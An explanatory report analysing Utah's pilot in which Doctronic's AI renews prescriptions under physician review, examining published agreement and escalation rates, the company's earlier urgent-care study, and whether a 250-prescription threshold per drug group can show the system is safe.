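These results suggest that a doctor isn't always needed to continue a drug safely, and the Scottish trial is good evidence that a fixed set of questions finds real problems. They are weaker evidence about software working alone, because the Scottish pharmacists met their patients in person and worked within a period that a doctor had set. Many of the nurses and pharmacists in the Cochrane review could also measure blood pressure, order tests and change a dose, none of which Doctronic's AI can do.

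### The call for suspension

The medical board asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. It also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every such proposal before it took effect. Alan Smith, the board's chair, summed up the state's message as "And no, you don't have a say in it." He told Perrone that he and his colleagues had learned of the program from the news.

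The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, replying that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the agreement included many of their suggestions. It reminded the board that its role is advisory and invited it to examine the pilot's data. It also objected that 11 members had produced the letter outside a public meeting, contrary to the state's open-meetings law. The board answered that objection when it ratified the letter in May.

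The state mainly argued that a physician was reviewing every renewal, and for phase one that was a good argument. Suspending the pilot would also have stopped the collection of evidence that both sides say they want.

The American College of Physicians was more concerned with the later phases. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until "clear, independently validated evidence" showed they were safe. A pharmacy editorial, *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, similarly argues that the evidence on medical AI in general may support supervised use in some tasks but does not justify unsupervised prescribing.

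### Results of the first five months

The state published the pilot's first results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. A physician reviewed each recommendation and agreed with 91% of them. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a confirming lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

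A second physician reviewed those disputed cases and usually sided with the AI. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises agreement to 97%. Physicians thought the AI was right to escalate in 69% of the cases it escalated and overly cautious in the other 31%.

The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests, on the assumption that the 69% covers all escalations. However, Fierce Healthcare describes it as covering "clinical escalations", which may exclude technical failures.

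| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was right | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The first physicians thought that 258 of the 1,000 requests, about a quarter, needed more than an immediate renewal, even though the drugs had been chosen because they seemed suitable. The AI escalated 193 of those 258, or 75%, and the physicians wanted more information on the other 65. If the disputed requests that the second physician approved are counted as routine, the AI escalated 193 of 215, or 90%.

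Those two figures are the most direct test so far of the fourth premise. Either can fairly be described as "most", but in phase two the AI would send the cases it missed to a pharmacy. At 20,000 requests a year, roughly 430 patients would receive a renewal that neither physician would have approved on the information available. Few of them would necessarily come to harm. The State of Utah presentation, the AI office's slides for the medical board, describes the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild.

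#### How far to trust the agreement rates

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare also describes the sample as small, and neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 100 cases in all, and so 72 recommendations to renew, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. With 250 cases, the range would narrow to 86% to 94%.

The 97% figure may overstate agreement because only disputed cases went to a second physician, whose opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. If second reviewers had also examined the renewals that the first reviewers approved, and had objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations. The state makes a fairer comparison in its slides, reporting that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but it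 also means physicians given the same answers often disagree about what a safe renewal requires.

Reviewers may also defer to the software. The American College of Physicians warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. Doctronic could test for this by asking some physicians to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. No published account describes such a test.

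Utah's other pilots set minimums that Doctronic's figures, 97% and 91%, can be compared with. Neither figure would meet Legion Health's 98% threshold, but under Nolla Health's 95% threshold the result would depend on the measure, since only the 97% figure would pass. Doctronic's agreement sets no minimum, so the AI office has to decide both the standard and which figure to compare with it.

The published summaries do not break down the results by drug or class, so the 91 percent agreement could combine near-perfect agreement on vitamins with much weaker agreement on blood thinners.

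Later sources add little. In March, Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reported Mello's concern that nobody planned an independent evaluation. The AI office has since started one, but no findings appear to be public. Doctronic told Perrone in July that it would publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year, but none on renewals seems to have appeared by early December.

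#### The cost of caution

The AI office welcomed the overly cautious escalations. It wrote in the data sheet that TechTarget quotes that reducing them safely would improve access in the long term, but "we aren't rushing to see that happen". According to its FAQ, the office writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

In the later phases, doctors will no longer review every case, so each escalation will take up a physician's time on a service Doctronic offers free. This will give the company a reason to loosen the system, and Oskowitz has already talked of tuning it to approve more requests.

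The prospect of lawsuits pushes the other way, but only if patients can win them. Mello objected that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed responsibility for harm, and the AI office found the same problem in its May memorandum. The terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap. Its slides list updated terms among the changes to the pilot, and it now requires companies to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves, according to its FAQ.

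### Why the 99.2% figure doesn't measure renewals

Before the pilot, the company's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, co-written by Doctronic founders Pavelle and Oskowitz. The study compared the AI's conclusions with those of the clinicians who had treated the patients. The main diagnosis matched in 81% of visits and the treatment plan in 99.2% (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026). The results convinced the two founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely and impressed the Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

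In 500 visits, the AI's and the clinician's diagnoses differed in about 95, but their treatment plans differed in only 4. So in roughly 90 visits they disagreed about what was wrong and still proposed matching treatments. This can easily happen in urgent care, because many minor illnesses call for rest, fluids and a painkiller whatever the diagnosis. A high match on treatment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even about urgent care.

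Renewals also differ from urgent care, where a patient arrives with a new complaint and the clinician has to work out the cause and start a treatment. A patient who wants more lisinopril already has a diagnosis and a treatment, and often has no complaint. The task is to notice whether something has changed since the last prescription. The study's headline results do not cover reading a pill bottle, comparing it with a dispensing record or deciding when to refuse a drug the patient wants.

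Bressman told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The state can fairly reply that phase one collects those data while a doctor protects each patient. Bressman's criticism will be stronger if the AI office ends that protection before independent reviewers report.

### What 250 prescriptions can show

Under the changed rule, each medication group needs 250 filled prescriptions to leave phase one, instead of 250 across the whole pilot. Fortune had already reported in January that the threshold was 250 renewals per medication category, so the parties may have intended this from early on and corrected the contract later.

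Requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, instead of 250 overall, is an improvement. Spread evenly over about 190 drugs, 250 prescriptions would be little more than one per drug. The change also means that renewals of blood-pressure tablets no longer count towards moving antidepressants and blood thinners out of phase one. If the groups are the nine classes in Schedule C, the AI will need 2,250 prescriptions before all of them can leave that phase.

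Even so, 250 renewals without serious harm in any group would be consistent with a true rate of serious harm of about 1.2%, as they would for blood thinners. At that rate, the chance of such a record is 0.988^250, or about 5%, so the record rules out only higher rates with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, the pilot would need about 3,000 renewals without serious harm.

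That calculation favors the pilot in two ways. First, a doctor approves every renewal in phase one, so if the AI recommends a dangerous renewal and the doctor stops it, no injury occurs. The absence of injuries therefore shows that the AI and the doctor are safe together. Judging the AI's safety on its own requires knowing how many bad recommendations the doctors caught.

A group of 250 prescriptions may also come from far fewer than 250 people. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts" and that many patients immediately request a second or third drug. Someone who renews three heart drugs would count three times in the same group, even though one unreported kidney problem could make all three renewals unsafe. The agreement originally counted patients, which avoided this problem.

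#### Allergy tablets as evidence about prednisone

No published document defines the medication groups. The only grouping in the signed agreement is Schedule C's classes. If the AI office uses those, cetirizine and prednisone will count as the same group.

Suppose their class reached its threshold with 250 renewals, 240 of cetirizine and similar drugs and 10 of prednisone, all without serious harm. The 10 prednisone renewals would still be compatible with a true rate of serious harm as high as 26% for that drug. Nobody believes the rate is close to that, but because of what doctors already know about prednisone, not because of the pilot.

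Renewing cetirizine, an allergy tablet, can expose faults that would also affect prednisone, because every renewal tests whether the software reads labels correctly, matches names and finds the latest dose. But cetirizine renewals can't show whether the AI notices rising blood sugar, thinning bones or a patient who should be on a lower dose, since those problems rarely arise with that drug.

The evidence can also go out of date. TechTarget reported that Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a system after approval without the same scrutiny. Doctronic says in its proposal that it will regularly update its clinical guidelines and feed results back into the AI's training. The agreement doesn't require a new count of 250 after a major change, so a group could leave phase one based on the record of a more cautious version than the one that later works alone.

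Waiting for more requests would solve some of these problems slowly, because few people take the rarer drugs and few of them are in danger when they request a renewal. Testing the AI on simulated patients would be faster and would put no patient at risk. An independent evaluator could write 100 prednisone cases, give half of them a change that should stop the renewal, and count how many the AI escalates. The evaluator could do the same with simulated patients who take apixaban and have black stools, or who take a combined contraceptive and have new migraine aura.
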